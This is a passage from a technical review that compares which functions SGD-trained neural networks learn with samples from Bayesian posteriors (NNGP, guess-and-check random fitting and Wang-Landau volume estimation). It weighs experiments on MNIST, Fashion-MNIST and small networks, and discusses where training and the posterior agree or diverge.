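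Valle Pérez and colleagues then trained the network on 118 of the 128 inputs, which leaves 2^10 = 1,024 functions that fit the training set. Plain SGD often failed to fit it, so they used Adam and a modified SGD that picks an example more often if the network recently got it wrong. For the posterior, they used the infinitely wide version of the network, the NNGP. They repeated this for many training sets drawn from one target function and averaged each function's probability over the sets. The averages from training and from the posterior were close, with some scatter.

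Averaging over training sets makes part of this agreement automatic. A function that differs from the target on some inputs fits a training set only if all of those inputs are among the ten left out. This happens for 7.8 per cent of training sets when the function differs on one input, 0.55 per cent when it differs on two, and 0.035 per cent when it differs on three. For all other training sets, both probabilities are zero, so both averages fall steeply as the number of differences grows. A learner that chose uniformly at random among the 1,024 fitting functions would show the same fall. A correlation between the averages is therefore weak evidence that training follows the prior.

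The same paper also contains evidence of disagreement. The match depended on the standard deviation that Valle Pérez and colleagues assumed for the weights and biases in the NNGP. A value of 10 gave the close match, and a value of 1 gave a significantly worse one. They also found that the weights of trained networks had about a tenth of the variance they had assumed.

This mattered for an upper bound on test error that Valle Pérez and colleagues had derived by assuming that SGD samples from the posterior. For a network with one hidden layer trained on handwritten digits, the bound was 16.9 per cent with the assumed variance, and the actual error was 3.1 per cent. With the measured variance, the bound rose above 50 per cent, which is no better than guessing. The spread of trained weights does not directly show which prior is right, because those weights also depend on the data. But they thought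 the result might mean that SGD favours good solutions more strongly than random sampling does, perhaps by finding flat minima more often than their volume would predict.

### A million networks trained on handwritten digits

Mingard and colleagues extended the comparison to larger networks and standard datasets. Their main experiment, on odd and even digits, used MNIST images, with 10,000 for training and 100 for testing. The network had two hidden layers of 1,024 units. They discarded runs that never fitted all the training labels. Most of their experiments used between 10,000 and a million trained networks, and this one used a million.

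They again took the posterior from the NNGP. With squared error and labels coded as −1 and +1, this posterior is a Gaussian with a known mean and covariance, so they drew a million samples from it directly and recorded the sign of each test output. They gave the training targets a noise variance of 0.002, which keeps the outputs on the training images within about 0.045 of their targets. Training is less strict because it stops once every sign is right. This difference probably matters little, since the match with the posterior stayed similar when they trained for 64 more passes.

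The two samples had 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.70 per cent of the training runs and 99.96 per cent of the posterior draws. The same few tens of functions made up 90 per cent of each distribution. The average posterior probability of a function that fits the training set is about 10^-30, so SGD and the posterior were concentrated on the same tiny fraction of the functions that fit. The agreement to within a factor of ten holds within that fraction.

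The other 2.3 per cent of training runs, about 23,000 of the million, ended at functions that the posterior sample did not contain. Only about 400 of the million posterior draws gave functions that training never found. If the two distributions were identical, these counts would be about equal, so training must give functions that are rare under the posterior more probability than the posterior does. Training's mean error was also slightly higher.

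Although the comparison covers 10^30 possible functions, it mainly tests whether SGD and the posterior get the same handful of images wrong equally often. Mingard and colleagues found that mistakes on different test images were nearly independent of each other. For both SGD and the posterior, multiplying the probabilities for single images predicted the probability of a whole function well. The networks almost never got most images wrong, and a few hard images accounted for most of the mistakes. Five uncertain images would be enough to produce 2^5 = 32 functions, about as many as carry 90 per cent of the probability. Any two good classifiers would probably struggle with the same badly written digits, so some agreement on the common functions is to be expected.

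The neural tangent kernel's mean error lies between those of SGD and the posterior, yet 34.2 per cent of SGD runs ended at functions that never appeared in ten million draws from the kernel. The kernel strongly favoured one function with two errors. Classifiers with similar error rates can therefore make quite different mistakes, so similar accuracy did not guarantee the match between SGD and the posterior.

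The result is also puzzling because, from the theory of wide networks, we would expect SGD to resemble the kernel more than the NNGP posterior. Mingard and colleagues suggested that the kernel's infinitely small training steps might explain the discrepancy, but they had not confirmed this. Wide-network theory cannot yet account for the agreement they found.

Near-independence also means that the "factor of ten" depends on the size of the test set. If training favoured some function by a factor of two on each block of 100 images, the factor on 1,000 images would be 2^10 = 1,024. Mingard and colleagues could not check larger test sets directly, because doubling the number of test images roughly squares the number of runs needed. They tried a second set of 100 images and found a similar match.

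### Other networks, data and optimisers

The match also held for convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across a whole image. Mingard and colleagues trained these on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Adding max-pooling, which keeps only the strongest response in each small patch, raised the probability of the most common one-error function under both the posterior and training. This is better evidence than a correlation in a single network, because changing the architecture moved both distributions in the same direction. With squared error, the posterior and the trained networks gave the same single function more than 99 per cent of the time.

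They also trained a recurrent network, which reads text word by word, to tell positive from negative film reviews, and a small network to classify radar returns from the ionosphere. The table compares these results with those for the digits. All four cases used squared error. "Shared" functions are those that appeared in both samples.

| Task | Mean error, training | Mean error, posterior | Training runs ending at shared functions | Posterior draws giving shared functions |
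|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1.88% | 1.61% | 97.70% | 99.96% |
| Film reviews | 5.22% | 5.04% | 77.0% | 54.1% |
| Radar returns | 4.59% | 5.41% | 99.8% | 43.1% |
| Digits, 20% of training labels random | 13.4% | 5.80% | 24.3% | 99.3% |

Small samples explain some of the low overlap. For the film reviews, Mingard and colleagues trained 2,200 networks and drew 26,000 posterior samples. A function with a probability of 1 in 5,000 would be missing from about two in three sets of 2,200 runs, even if training and the posterior agreed perfectly. The radar result may have a similar cause, but it differs from the digits result in that nearly every training run ended at a function in the posterior sample, while more than half of the posterior draws gave functions that training did not find. The trained networks also made fewer errors than the posterior samples on this task.

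Comparing optimisers gives evidence of a gap between the training distribution and the posterior without requiring an estimate of the posterior. The posterior is the same whichever optimiser we use, so if two optimisers produce different distributions, at most one of them can match it exactly. With cross-entropy and batches of 128 digits, the mean error was 1.02 per cent for RMSprop, 1.23 for Adadelta, 2.20 for Adam and 2.63 for Adagrad. All four are variants of SGD that adapt the step sizes in different ways. Their function probabilities all correlated well with the estimated posterior, but Adam's were much closer to Adagrad's than to RMSprop's or Adadelta's at the same batch size.

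Batch size also shifted the distribution. With Adam and cross-entropy, the mean error rose from 1.13 per cent with batches of 32 to 2.20 per cent with batches of 128 and 2.67 per cent with batches of 512. Quadrupling the learning rate at batch size 512 lowered the error to 2.14 per cent, and the probabilities of the common functions then closely resembled those at batch size 128. Smith and Le's noise scale predicts this, since it depends on the learning rate divided by the batch size. With squared error, larger batches instead gave lower error, because training converged more often on a few functions that were already the most probable. The strength of the noise therefore affects which functions training finds, but the direction of the effect depends on the loss.

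Longer training also changed the results under cross-entropy. When Mingard and colleagues kept training with Adam for 64 error-free passes, the mean error fell from 2.20 to 1.73 per cent and the function probabilities scattered less around the posterior's. They suggest that the extra time may let the optimiser get closer to its long-run distribution. Longer training need not bring the distribution closer to the posterior in general, since the two-weight unit's training distribution passed through the posterior and then moved away.

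The amount of training data had a larger effect than any other ordinary setting. As the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 digits, Adam's mean error fell from 6.65 to 0.89 per cent and its match with the posterior became much closer. In a similar series with Adagrad and squared error, the posterior sample covered only about 40 per cent of the training distribution at 1,000 images. Some loss of overlap is inevitable when the probability is spread over more functions. But more data also makes any two reasonable learners agree, because it leaves fewer plausible functions to choose from. The comparison is therefore most informative about which functions training itself favours when the data leave many functions open, and the match was worst in those cases.

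### When a fifth of the training labels are random

Training and the posterior disagree most clearly in the random-label experiment by Mingard and colleagues, where about three-quarters of the training runs ended at functions that the posterior sample did not contain. Trained networks got an average of 6.7 of the 50 test images wrong, against 2.9 for the posterior. With clean labels, the same set-up gave a mean error of 2.64 per cent for training and 3.22 per cent for the posterior, and training found essentially every function in the posterior sample.

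Some of the mismatch between functions again arises because the number of possible functions grows quickly with the number of mistakes. There are 19,600 ways to get three images out of 50 wrong, and about 100 million ways to get seven wrong. A network that typically makes seven mistakes will therefore rarely repeat a function, even in 100,000 runs. But that many runs are enough to measure the mean error accurately, so limited sampling can't explain why the trained networks made more than twice as many mistakes.

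The posterior's weaker preference for a few functions, to which Mingard and colleagues attribute the mismatch, explains the scatter better than the difference in mean error. If training over-produced some functions and under-produced others regardless of their accuracy, these deviations would largely cancel out among the many functions with the same number of errors, and the mean error would barely change. Training must therefore have systematically favoured functions with more errors, compared with this posterior.

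It remains unclear whether gradient descent or the infinite-width approximation causes the mismatch. The finite network's posterior might also have a high error on these data, as the trained networks do. In that case, training could be sampling from that posterior fairly well, and the NNGP would be a poor approximation of it. Distinguishing the two explanations would require samples from the finite network's posterior.

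### How good is the estimate of the posterior?

The evidence that an NNGP can be used in place of a real network comes from a test by Valle Pérez and colleagues. They drew ten million random weight settings for a network with two hidden layers of 784 units, recorded the labels it gave to ten digits, and found that the frequencies agreed extremely well with those from the NNGP. But this tested the prior on only ten labels. The posterior in the digit experiment depends on the prior over 10,100 images at once, where small errors in the approximation have many more chances to accumulate.

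Cross-entropy requires a further approximation. For this loss, Mingard and colleagues used the 0-1 likelihood because training stops as soon as every label is right. The posterior probability of a function is then P(f)/P(S), where P(f) is the prior probability of all its training and test labels together, and P(S) is that of the training labels alone. Under the NNGP, each of these is the probability that a set of correlated Gaussian outputs all have the required signs. There is an exact formula for two images, which gives a probability of 1/3 that both outputs are positive if their correlation is 0.5, but no such formula exists for thousands of images.

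Expectation propagation gets around this by replacing each condition on a sign, such as "the output for this image is positive", with a Gaussian factor that approximates it. To adjust a factor, it puts the true condition back in the factor's place, calculates the resulting mean and variance of that output, and chooses a new factor that reproduces them. It does this for one factor at a time until the factors stop changing. The product of the prior and all the factors is a Gaussian, whose total probability is easy to calculate. Doing this with the training labels gives P(S), and repeating it with the test labels included gives P(f).

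The method has large errors in some cases. When nearly all the posterior probability should lie on the functions that training found, the estimates for those functions should add up to about 1. They did not, so Mingard and colleagues scaled them to add up to 1, multiplying by 3.59 for the digits, 97 for the radar data and 115,000 for the film reviews. This correction forces the overall level of the posterior to match, so only the relative probabilities of different functions count as evidence. Mingard and colleagues think that expectation propagation distorts these as well, because it underestimates probabilities by an amount that varies from function to function. Valle Pérez and colleagues had earlier thought that it overestimated them.

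Mingard and colleagues also ran one comparison without either approximation. They returned to the network with seven yes-or-no inputs, drew 10^10 random weight settings and kept those that fitted the training set, which was 32 of the 128 possible inputs. This guess-and-check method samples from the finite network's exact 0-1 posterior. Across the target functions they tried, the posterior and training probabilities correlated and were of similar size. With cross-entropy loss, SGD consistently found the most likely functions with about twice their posterior probability.

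A factor of two matters in this system, even though the probabilities span many orders of magnitude, because the most likely function dominated. If its posterior probability were 0.3, for example, training would find it 60 per cent of the time. Mingard and colleagues note that a difference of this size can noticeably change the average error.

In the same test, expectation propagation was close to the exact posterior for some of the simplest target functions, but it greatly underestimated the probabilities for more complex ones. For the most complex targets, no function came up more than once in its samples. The squared-error posterior did better, which is a reason to trust the squared-error results for the digits more. Even the most complex targets were fairly simple, because guess and check would otherwise have found too few fits. Larger tests of finite networks by random sampling face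 the same difficulty.

Estimating the posterior more carefully doesn't help with functions that training rarely finds, because counting runs can't measure how rare they are. If a function never appears in a million runs, we can be 95 per cent confident that its probability is below about 3 in a million, but it could be one in a million or 10^-60. Mingard and colleagues estimated that the posterior probabilities of functions that fit the digits vary over hundreds of orders of magnitude. They could estimate posterior probabilities for functions with any number of errors, but they could only conjecture that SGD follows the same pattern. Even the posterior estimates were rough. Added up over every level of error, they came to about 0.1 when the total should have been 1.

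The measured agreement therefore covers perhaps a thousand common functions out of 10^30. Each function is only a list of 100 labels, so networks that share one may still behave differently on other inputs, which matters for claims about deception.

### Changing the prior on purpose

The networks in all of these experiments had a strong simplicity bias, so something else they had in common could have produced the same results. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, addressed this by varying the prior. They used ten-layer networks whose units apply tanh, an S-shaped function. When such a network's random weights are large, small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer until similar inputs get unrelated outputs. In this chaotic regime, random weights produce complex functions much more often.

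Whether simple functions get most of the probability depends on how fast the number of functions grows with complexity and how fast the prior probability of each one falls. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each one has a prior probability proportional to 2^−K, every level of complexity gets about the same total probability. If the prior falls only as 2^(−0.9K), the total at each level grows as 2^(0.1K), so a level 100 bits higher gets 2^10 = 1,024 times as much probability.

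Mingard, Rees and colleagues found both situations in networks with seven yes-or-no inputs. With a weight scale of 1, the total probability was nearly the same at most levels of complexity. With a weight scale of 8, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, but complex functions made up most of the total probability because there were so many more of them.

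They then predicted how complex the trained networks would be. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs fits m random training examples with probability of about (1 − ε)^m. If ε is 0.1 and m is 64, this is about 0.1 per cent. For each level of complexity, they averaged this probability over the five most accurate functions and multiplied the average by the prior probability of that complexity. They compared these predictions with 1,000 trained networks for each of several targets and training-set sizes. The predictions captured the main trends. Networks with small initial weights typically learned functions simpler than the target, while those with large ones learned more complex functions and made more mistakes on simple targets.

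The factor (1 − ε)^m would be the same for any learner that fits its training set, so its contribution to the match is not evidence about SGD in particular. The contrast between small and large weights is more informative, because the data were the same and the results changed with the prior. This is good evidence that the prior strongly influences training, but weaker evidence that training samples functions in proportion to the posterior, because the comparison pools all functions of similar complexity.

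Changing the weight scale also introduces a confounder, because it changes both the prior and the starting point of training. A network that starts with large weights may retain more of its initial complex behaviour for reasons unrelated to posterior sampling. Starting every network from small weights while varying only the prior used for the prediction would not solve the problem, because P_B is defined by the initialisation distribution.

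For larger networks trained on digits and on CIFAR-10 photographs, Mingard, Rees and colleagues found that larger initial weights again gave worse test error, but they could not calculate the posterior for comparison. They are also cautious about extending the result to modern systems. In the earlier version of the paper, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), they attributed much of the progress in models such as GPT-4 to biases that go well beyond simplicity. In the 2025 version, they say that these biases probably come from the optimiser. If that is right, the prior may matter most in small networks like those in these experiments.

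In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) compared SGD with the posterior by grouping whole solutions into clusters. They trained many identical networks to separate two interlocking crescents of points, and approximated the posterior with Langevin dynamics that uses random batches. SGD ended in one of the clusters more often than the posterior samples did. They attribute this to SGD moving, late in training, like a particle diffusing through porous rock, which makes some low-loss regions harder to reach than others. They derived a correction that amounts to changing the posterior's temperature, and it made the two distributions almost coincide.

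However, the correction contains an adjustable length scale, which Hennick and De Baerdemacker chose by checking how well the theory fitted the distribution of SGD solutions, so a good match is only weak support for the theory. Because a change of temperature makes the common solutions either more dominant or less so, no single temperature could correct all three differences found between SGD and the exact posterior. In the networks with seven inputs and cross-entropy, SGD favoured the most likely functions more than the posterior did. On the digits with squared error, it spread more of its probability over rare functions than the posterior did, and with random labels this difference was much larger.

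## Drawing random weights until they fit the data

Most of the comparisons so far replaced a network's own posterior with that of an infinitely wide network. Guess and check avoids this substitution by sampling the 0-1 posterior exactly at any width. If f fits the training set, it makes up a fraction P(f) of all random draws and therefore P(f)/P(S) of the draws we keep, where P(S) is again the total prior of all the functions that fit.

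The difficulty is the number of draws, which averages 1/P(S) for each network kept. Adding the training examples one at a time shows how quickly this grows:

P(S) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here pᵢ is the probability that a random network that fits the first i − 1 examples also gets example i right. If networks labelled images by flipping a coin, every factor would be 1/2, so 16 images would take about 65,536 draws and 32 images about 4.3 billion. For real networks, the average of pᵢ over possible next examples is the accuracy of guess and check on new data, which improves as the training set grows. But the number of draws still grows exponentially if that accuracy levels off below 100 per cent. At 90 per cent, every further 100 examples multiply the number of draws by about 38,000. Guess-and-check experiments on images have therefore mostly used two classes and a few dozen training images.

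### Random networks against trained ones

In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) tested whether good generalisation depends on gradient descent. They used guess and check, drawing all the weights at random, each uniformly between −1 and 1, until the network fitted the training data. The network was LeNet, a small convolutional network, with more than 10,000 weights, and the training data were 2 to 32 images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10. A network of this size can fit those images and still misclassify 10,000 test images. But the random networks that fitted the training images were much better than linear classifiers, and their test accuracy was comparable to that of networks trained with SGD. This led to the volume hypothesis, that solutions that generalise well are easy to find because they fill most of the weight space that fits the data.

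Chiang and colleagues compared random and trained networks only within narrow ranges of loss, which they measured after normalising each layer. They normalised because LeNet's units are rectified linear, so multiplying all the weights in a layer by a positive number rescales the outputs without changing any label. Once the labels are right, enlarging the weights pushes the cross-entropy loss towards zero. In slides about the paper, *Loss landscape is all you need*, Chiang notes that SGD would do "much much better" if the comparison did not control for normalised loss, because most random fits have higher losses. The match therefore applies to a low-loss subset of the random fits, whereas the 0-1 posterior includes all of them.

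In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) found that the comparison also depends on the starting weights. They produced 2,000 LeNets with SGD and 2,000 with guess and check, all fitting the same 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, and tested them on all 2,008 test images of those digits. With weights drawn between −1 and 1, average accuracy was 83.6 per cent for SGD and 82.8 per cent for guess and check, even without sorting by loss. Chiang's slides suggest a much larger gap without sorting, perhaps because the training settings differed. With Kaiming initialisation, a standard method that draws smaller weights for units with more inputs, SGD averaged 96.3 per cent. Guess and check stayed about the same, because rescaling a layer doesn't change the predicted labels.

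Large starting weights make the network's outputs large, so once it gets the labels right, the loss and its gradient are already tiny. For example, if the score for the correct label exceeds the other by 20, the slope of the logistic loss is about 2 × 10^-9. SGD then barely changes the weights after the first fit, much as when we stopped training the two-weight unit at that point.

This experiment shows, without any approximation, that training can differ from the posterior. Uniform weights between −1 and 1 and uniform Kaiming weights give exactly the same function prior, and so the same 0-1 posterior, but SGD reaches very different accuracies when it starts from one rather than the other. At most one of the two training distributions can therefore match the posterior. Because accuracy lies between 0 and 100 per cent, two distributions whose mean accuracies differ by 13.5 points must place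 at least 13.5 per cent of their probability on different functions. Peleg and Hein found similar results for the digits 3 and 5, for two pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, and with 4 or 32 training images.

### Training a network that already fits

Peleg and Hein also started SGD from 500 random networks that already fitted the 16 images, and so were exact samples from the 0-1 posterior. Training improved nearly all of them and raised their mean test accuracy from 82.5 to 95 per cent. The finished networks looked no different from those SGD produced from ordinary starting weights, so fitting the data beforehand gave no advantage.

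Each run made 60 passes through the data in batches of two, or 480 steps, though the networks predicted every label correctly before the first step. They still changed during training because cross-entropy loss keeps falling as correct predictions become more confident. Mingard and colleagues stopped most of their runs at the first error-free pass, so they would have stopped these almost immediately. Some of the difference between the two sets of experiments could therefore come from how long training continues.

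But extra training probably isn't the whole explanation. Peleg and Hein also looked at ordinary runs after a single pass, only eight steps. These networks had not converged, but their average accuracy was already higher than that of the random fits.

The same runs help separate the effect of margin, the distance from an image to the nearest point where the network would change its label. Let g(x) be the difference between the network's two output scores for image x, and let L be the maximum rate at which g changes with the image. The label flips only where g reaches zero, so the margin is at least |g(x)|/L. Enlarging a layer's weights multiplies g and L by the same factor, so this ratio stays the same. Peleg and Hein estimated L from the steepest slope of g at any training or test image, so they measured the margin only approximately.

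Fully trained networks had much larger margins than random fits, which is consistent with their higher accuracy. After one pass, the trained networks' margins were about as small as those of the random fits. But when Peleg and Hein compared networks with similar normalised losses, those trained by SGD were still more accurate. A preference for large margins therefore explains at most part of SGD's advantage here.

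### Wider and deeper networks

Peleg and Hein varied the width of LeNet, from 269 weights to 43,746, and repeated the experiment with a fully connected network and a small residual network. As the networks widened, SGD became more accurate and its margins grew. The accuracy of the random fits hardly changed, apart from a slight improvement among the narrower LeNets on CIFAR-10, and the share of random draws that fitted the data stayed nearly constant. The gap between SGD and the 0-1 posterior therefore grew with width, almost entirely because SGD's solutions changed.

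Chiang and colleagues concluded that guess and check, too, works better with wider networks. Peleg and Hein trace that result to how the loss was normalised, which was by dividing it by the product of the layers' weight norms. This product depends on width in ways that have little to do with the function the network computes. When Peleg and Hein divided by the estimated slope L instead, wider networks did worse at a fixed loss. They rely mainly on plain test accuracy, which avoids the choice of normalisation.

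They also found that SGD misses good solutions in narrow networks when the training set is small. The narrowest networks had much higher test accuracy when trained on 400 images instead of a few dozen, so weights that generalise well do exist at that width.

Extra layers had a more similar effect on the two methods. Random fits became less accurate with depth, and SGD either became less accurate or stayed level. Deep networks also fitted the training data less often by chance, which suggests that their random weights compute more complex functions. This is some evidence that the prior influences training, because a change that made the posterior worse often made the trained networks worse too. Peleg and Hein don't conclude that depth is harmful in general, since deep networks do well with enough data. The width and depth trends both persisted with 128 training images of the digits 0 and 7.

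### Two theorems about width and depth

Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, studied a simpler problem in which they could prove how width and depth affect guess and check. The task is to recover a hidden matrix from fewer measurements than it has entries. Each measurement multiplies the entries by known numbers and adds up the results. The network represents its answer as a product of weight matrices,

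W = W_d σ(W_{d−1} ⋯ σ(W₁))

where d is the depth and σ is an activation function acting on each entry. The training loss is the squared error on the measurements. The generalisation loss is the squared error on all the directions at right angles to them, which the measurements leave undetermined.

Their theorem on width says that guess and check eventually does no better than chance. For any fixed thresholds a and b on the two losses,

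P(generalisation loss < b | training loss < a) − P(generalisation loss < b) → 0

as the width goes to infinity. The activation must satisfy σ(−z) = −σ(z), as tanh and linear units do, along with some mild regularity conditions. The weights must be independent draws from a symmetric distribution with finite moments and some probability near zero, with the usual scaling by layer size. If they are Gaussian, the difference shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the width.

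The proof shows that the entries of W become independent Gaussians as the network widens. Under that prior, errors on the measured directions carry no information about errors at right angles to them, so selecting networks that fit the data does not reduce errors in those other directions. Likewise, in the two-weight unit under squared error, the data fixed w₁ and left w₂ with its prior distribution.

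Gradient descent can do much better. Alexander and colleagues cite a theorem by Soltanolkotabi and colleagues which guarantees that, with high probability, gradient descent reaches a low generalisation loss on two-layer networks with linear units. The theorem assumes that the measurements satisfy a restricted isometry property, meaning that they preserve the size of every low-rank matrix (one built from only a few independent rows) to within a fixed percentage. Alexander and colleagues describe the two theorems together as the first proof that guess and check can be worse than gradient descent.

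However, the theorems use different starting distributions. The gradient descent theorem requires tiny starting weights, whose variance shrinks at least as fast as k^(−27/2) for width k, while the guess and check theorem keeps the scale of the prior fixed. The two theorems therefore don't compare gradient descent with the posterior defined by its own initialisation. If gradient descent started from the usual scale, the results of Lee and colleagues on wide networks suggest that it would do no better than guess and check in the linear case, because each weight would hardly move and the unmeasured directions would stay at their random starting values. This is an inference from the two theories, and Alexander and colleagues tested gradient descent only from small starting weights.

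Depth has the opposite effect. In their second theorem, the probability that a fitting network has a generalisation loss above a fixed multiple of the training threshold falls in proportion to 1/d. This theorem needs stronger assumptions:

- The units are linear.
- The hidden matrix has rank one and norm one.
- The measurements satisfy the restricted isometry property for matrices of rank up to two.
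- The weights are Gaussian, rescaled so that their product has norm one.

Multiplying many random matrices stretches some directions more than others, and this imbalance grows with each multiplication until the product is close to rank one. A deep network's prior therefore favours matrices like the hidden one. The theorem doesn't cover hidden matrices of higher rank, which would not benefit from this preference.

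Experiments with 5 × 5 matrices and 15 measurements agreed with both theorems. Guess and check generalised worse as width increased and better as depth increased, up to ten layers. The same trends held for leaky rectified units, which the theorems don't cover. Guess and check needed too many draws to run with ordinary rectified units. The width theorem doesn't settle whether a stricter training threshold at each width would restore good generalisation.

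On images, depth made random fits worse and width made little difference. In the matrix problem, depth made them better and width made them worse. So neither width nor depth improves the posterior in general. Either one helps when it makes functions like the target more common among random networks.

### Estimating volumes without drawing from them

Guess and check becomes impossible with a few hundred images from ten classes. For one of the architectures that Pakman and colleagues studied, a typical random network that fitted 300 digits had a test accuracy of 66.6 per cent. Even if each image from the 31st to the 300th had multiplied the expected number of draws by only 1/0.666, those 270 images would together have multiplied it by about 10^47. Statistical physicists face the same problem when they count the arrangements of a material that have a rare energy. They guide a random walk into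 the rare regions to estimate the density of states, which is the number or volume of arrangements at each energy. For networks, training and test performance take the place of energy.

In *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022), Ge Zhang used this approach on a small network that separated two spirals of points. Among the weights with no training errors, those in the largest volumes did very well on test data. Yang, Zhang and colleagues extended the work to four tasks in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability* (2025). They confined the weights to a box and moved them like particles in a molecular simulation to estimate the entropy, which is the logarithm of the volume, at each combination of training loss and test performance. At low training loss, the networks that filled the most volume generally did better on test data than those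 SGD found.

This looks like the reverse of what Peleg and Hein found, but the amount of data and the posterior were different. Yang and colleagues compared networks at equal training loss. Because the weights are confined to a box, a network can't lower its loss indefinitely by enlarging them, so networks with low loss probably tend to have larger margins. The 0-1 posterior doesn't favour larger margins. In the journal version (2026), Yang and colleagues report that the high-volume networks have a larger advantage when the networks are narrower. Pakman and colleagues point out that in one of the tasks this advantage disappears once the networks are wide enough. This agrees with Peleg and Hein's finding that SGD improves with width while random fits hardly change.

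Even if the two methods reached equal test accuracy, they could be finding networks that differ in other ways. In *The Grokked Illusion* (2026), networks sampled by volume and networks trained with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, both generalised perfectly on modular arithmetic. After both groups memorised some new, noisy data, the volume-sampled networks kept about 95 per cent accuracy on the original task, while the trained ones fell to about 75 per cent.

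### The Wang-Landau algorithm

Pakman and colleagues wanted the density of states for the 0-1 case, where only the number of correct labels matters. Their networks have between 75,958 and 151,862 weights, each either +1 or −1, so only a finite number of weight settings can give any combination of training and test accuracy. They write g(A, Q) for the number of settings that get A training images right and have test accuracy Q.

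An ordinary random walk almost never visits rare combinations. The Wang-Landau algorithm makes them easier to reach by accepting moves into common combinations less often. Suppose one combination contains 1,000 times as many networks as another. If the walk always accepts moves from the common one to the rare one, but accepts only one in 1,000 moves back, it spends equal time in both. The right acceptance rates depend on g, which is unknown, so the algorithm adjusts its estimate of g until the visits even out. It works as follows:

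1. Set the estimate of g to 1 everywhere, and set an update factor F to e, or about 2.718.
2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights and calculate the new accuracies, A′ and Q′. Pakman and colleagues flipped between three and nine weights at a time.
3. Accept the change with probability min(1, g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′)). Otherwise keep the old weights.
4. Multiply g by F at the current combination of accuracies, and add one to the count of visits there.
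5. When every combination has nearly as many visits as the average (typically at least 80 per cent), reset the counts and replace F with its square root. Repeat until F is almost 1.

Every visit raises the estimate at the current combination, which makes the walk less likely to return there. F starts large, so the estimate changes quickly but crudely at first, and the corrections become finer as F shrinks. Pakman and colleagues stopped when the logarithm of F had fallen from 1 to 2^-17.

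To save time, they ran four or six walks in parallel over overlapping ranges of accuracy, and sometimes swapped networks between walks. They estimated g only for networks with at most five training errors and for a ten-percentage-point band of test accuracies around the peak. Even so, a run on 300 or 600 images took between 274 and 645 hours, with up to 969 million steps per walk.

The row of g for networks that classify every training image correctly then gives the test accuracy of guess and check. The counts in that row fall so quickly on either side of their peak that a random network that fits the training data will almost certainly have a test accuracy close to the peak. The method thus finds the typical test accuracy of samples from the 0-1 posterior without having to guess weights until they fit.

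### The gap with 30, 300 and 600 images

Pakman and colleagues compared the peak with gradient descent using the whole training set at each step (GD) and with SGD using small batches. The table gives the test accuracy of each minus that of random sampling, in percentage points. The "deeper" network has an extra convolutional layer, and the "wider" one has twice as many units in its hidden fully connected layer.

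| Data and network | GD, 30 images | GD, 300 | GD, 600 | SGD, 30 images | SGD, 300 | SGD, 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 30.2 | 16.6 | 13.5 | 27.4 | 11.7 | 6.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 25.7 | 8.3 | 12.6 | 16.7 | 6.5 | 7.1 |
| MNIST, wider | 28.6 | 15.4 | 11.9 | 27.1 | 14.9 | 10.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 27.1 | 14.4 | 9.1 | 24.6 | 7.3 | 8.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 21.2 | 11.3 | 5.4 | 17.5 | 6.1 | 6.8 |
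| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 27.8 | 15.5 | 11.5 | 25.6 | 14.9 | 11.7 |

All twelve gaps shrink between 30 and 300 images. Between 300 and 600, eight continue to shrink and four grow. The largest increase, from 8.3 to 12.6 points, is for the deeper network on MNIST with GD. GD's accuracy there varied by around five points between runs, so the increase may be noise. The other three increases are about one point or less.

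A gap in percentage points can also shrink because both methods make fewer errors. For the base network on MNIST, random sampling's error rate was 71.5 per cent with 30 images, 33.4 with 300 and 25.0 with 600, while GD's was 41.3, 16.8 and 11.5 per cent. In relative terms, the gap widened with more data, as random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors as GD with 30 images, 2.0 times with 300 and 2.2 times with 600.

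Pakman and colleagues suggest that data size explains why the earlier studies disagree, since Peleg and Hein used very few images and Yang and colleagues used more. But their own results explain only part of the disagreement. Even with 600 images, random sampling was between 5 and 14 points behind trained networks, whereas Yang and colleagues generally found the high-volume networks ahead of SGD. Network width and the treatment of training loss may therefore matter too.

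The restriction to binary weights also limits the comparison. Gradient descent can't take small steps between +1 and −1, so Pakman and colleagues used BinaryConnect, which stores continuous weights and rounds them to +1 or −1 when computing outputs. This training may find different solutions from ordinary SGD, and the prior over binary weights may favour different functions from the usual Gaussian one. For example, Pakman and colleagues' random fits improved by about two points on MNIST in wider networks, while Peleg and Hein's hardly changed. In most cases the small-batch runs were also less accurate than full-batch GD and varied more, so some of the smaller gaps between SGD and the random fits may reflect poorer training instead of better agreement.

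### Why the gap nearly vanished with 10,000 images

In the digit experiment by Mingard and colleagues, which used 10,000 images, the posterior's mean error was slightly lower than SGD's. This differs sharply from the finding that random fits made twice as many errors as trained networks. No study has isolated the cause, but the experiments differ in at least three ways that could contribute to the discrepancy.

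Data size probably explains some of the difference. With 10,000 images, few plausible functions remain, and Mingard and colleagues found a closer match as they added data. But if the ratio of errors kept growing as it did between 30 and 600 images, more data would make random sampling look relatively worse. Data size can explain the whole difference only if this trend reverses above 600 images.

Width is another possible explanation, because Mingard and colleagues used the posterior for infinitely wide networks, the NNGP, while Peleg and Hein sampled finite ones. Peleg and Hein argue that the infinite-width approximation doesn't apply to practical networks, but the accuracy of their random fits barely changed as network size varied more than a hundredfold. If that continues to infinite width, the NNGP's 0-1 posterior should be about as inaccurate as guess and check, and width would explain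 little.

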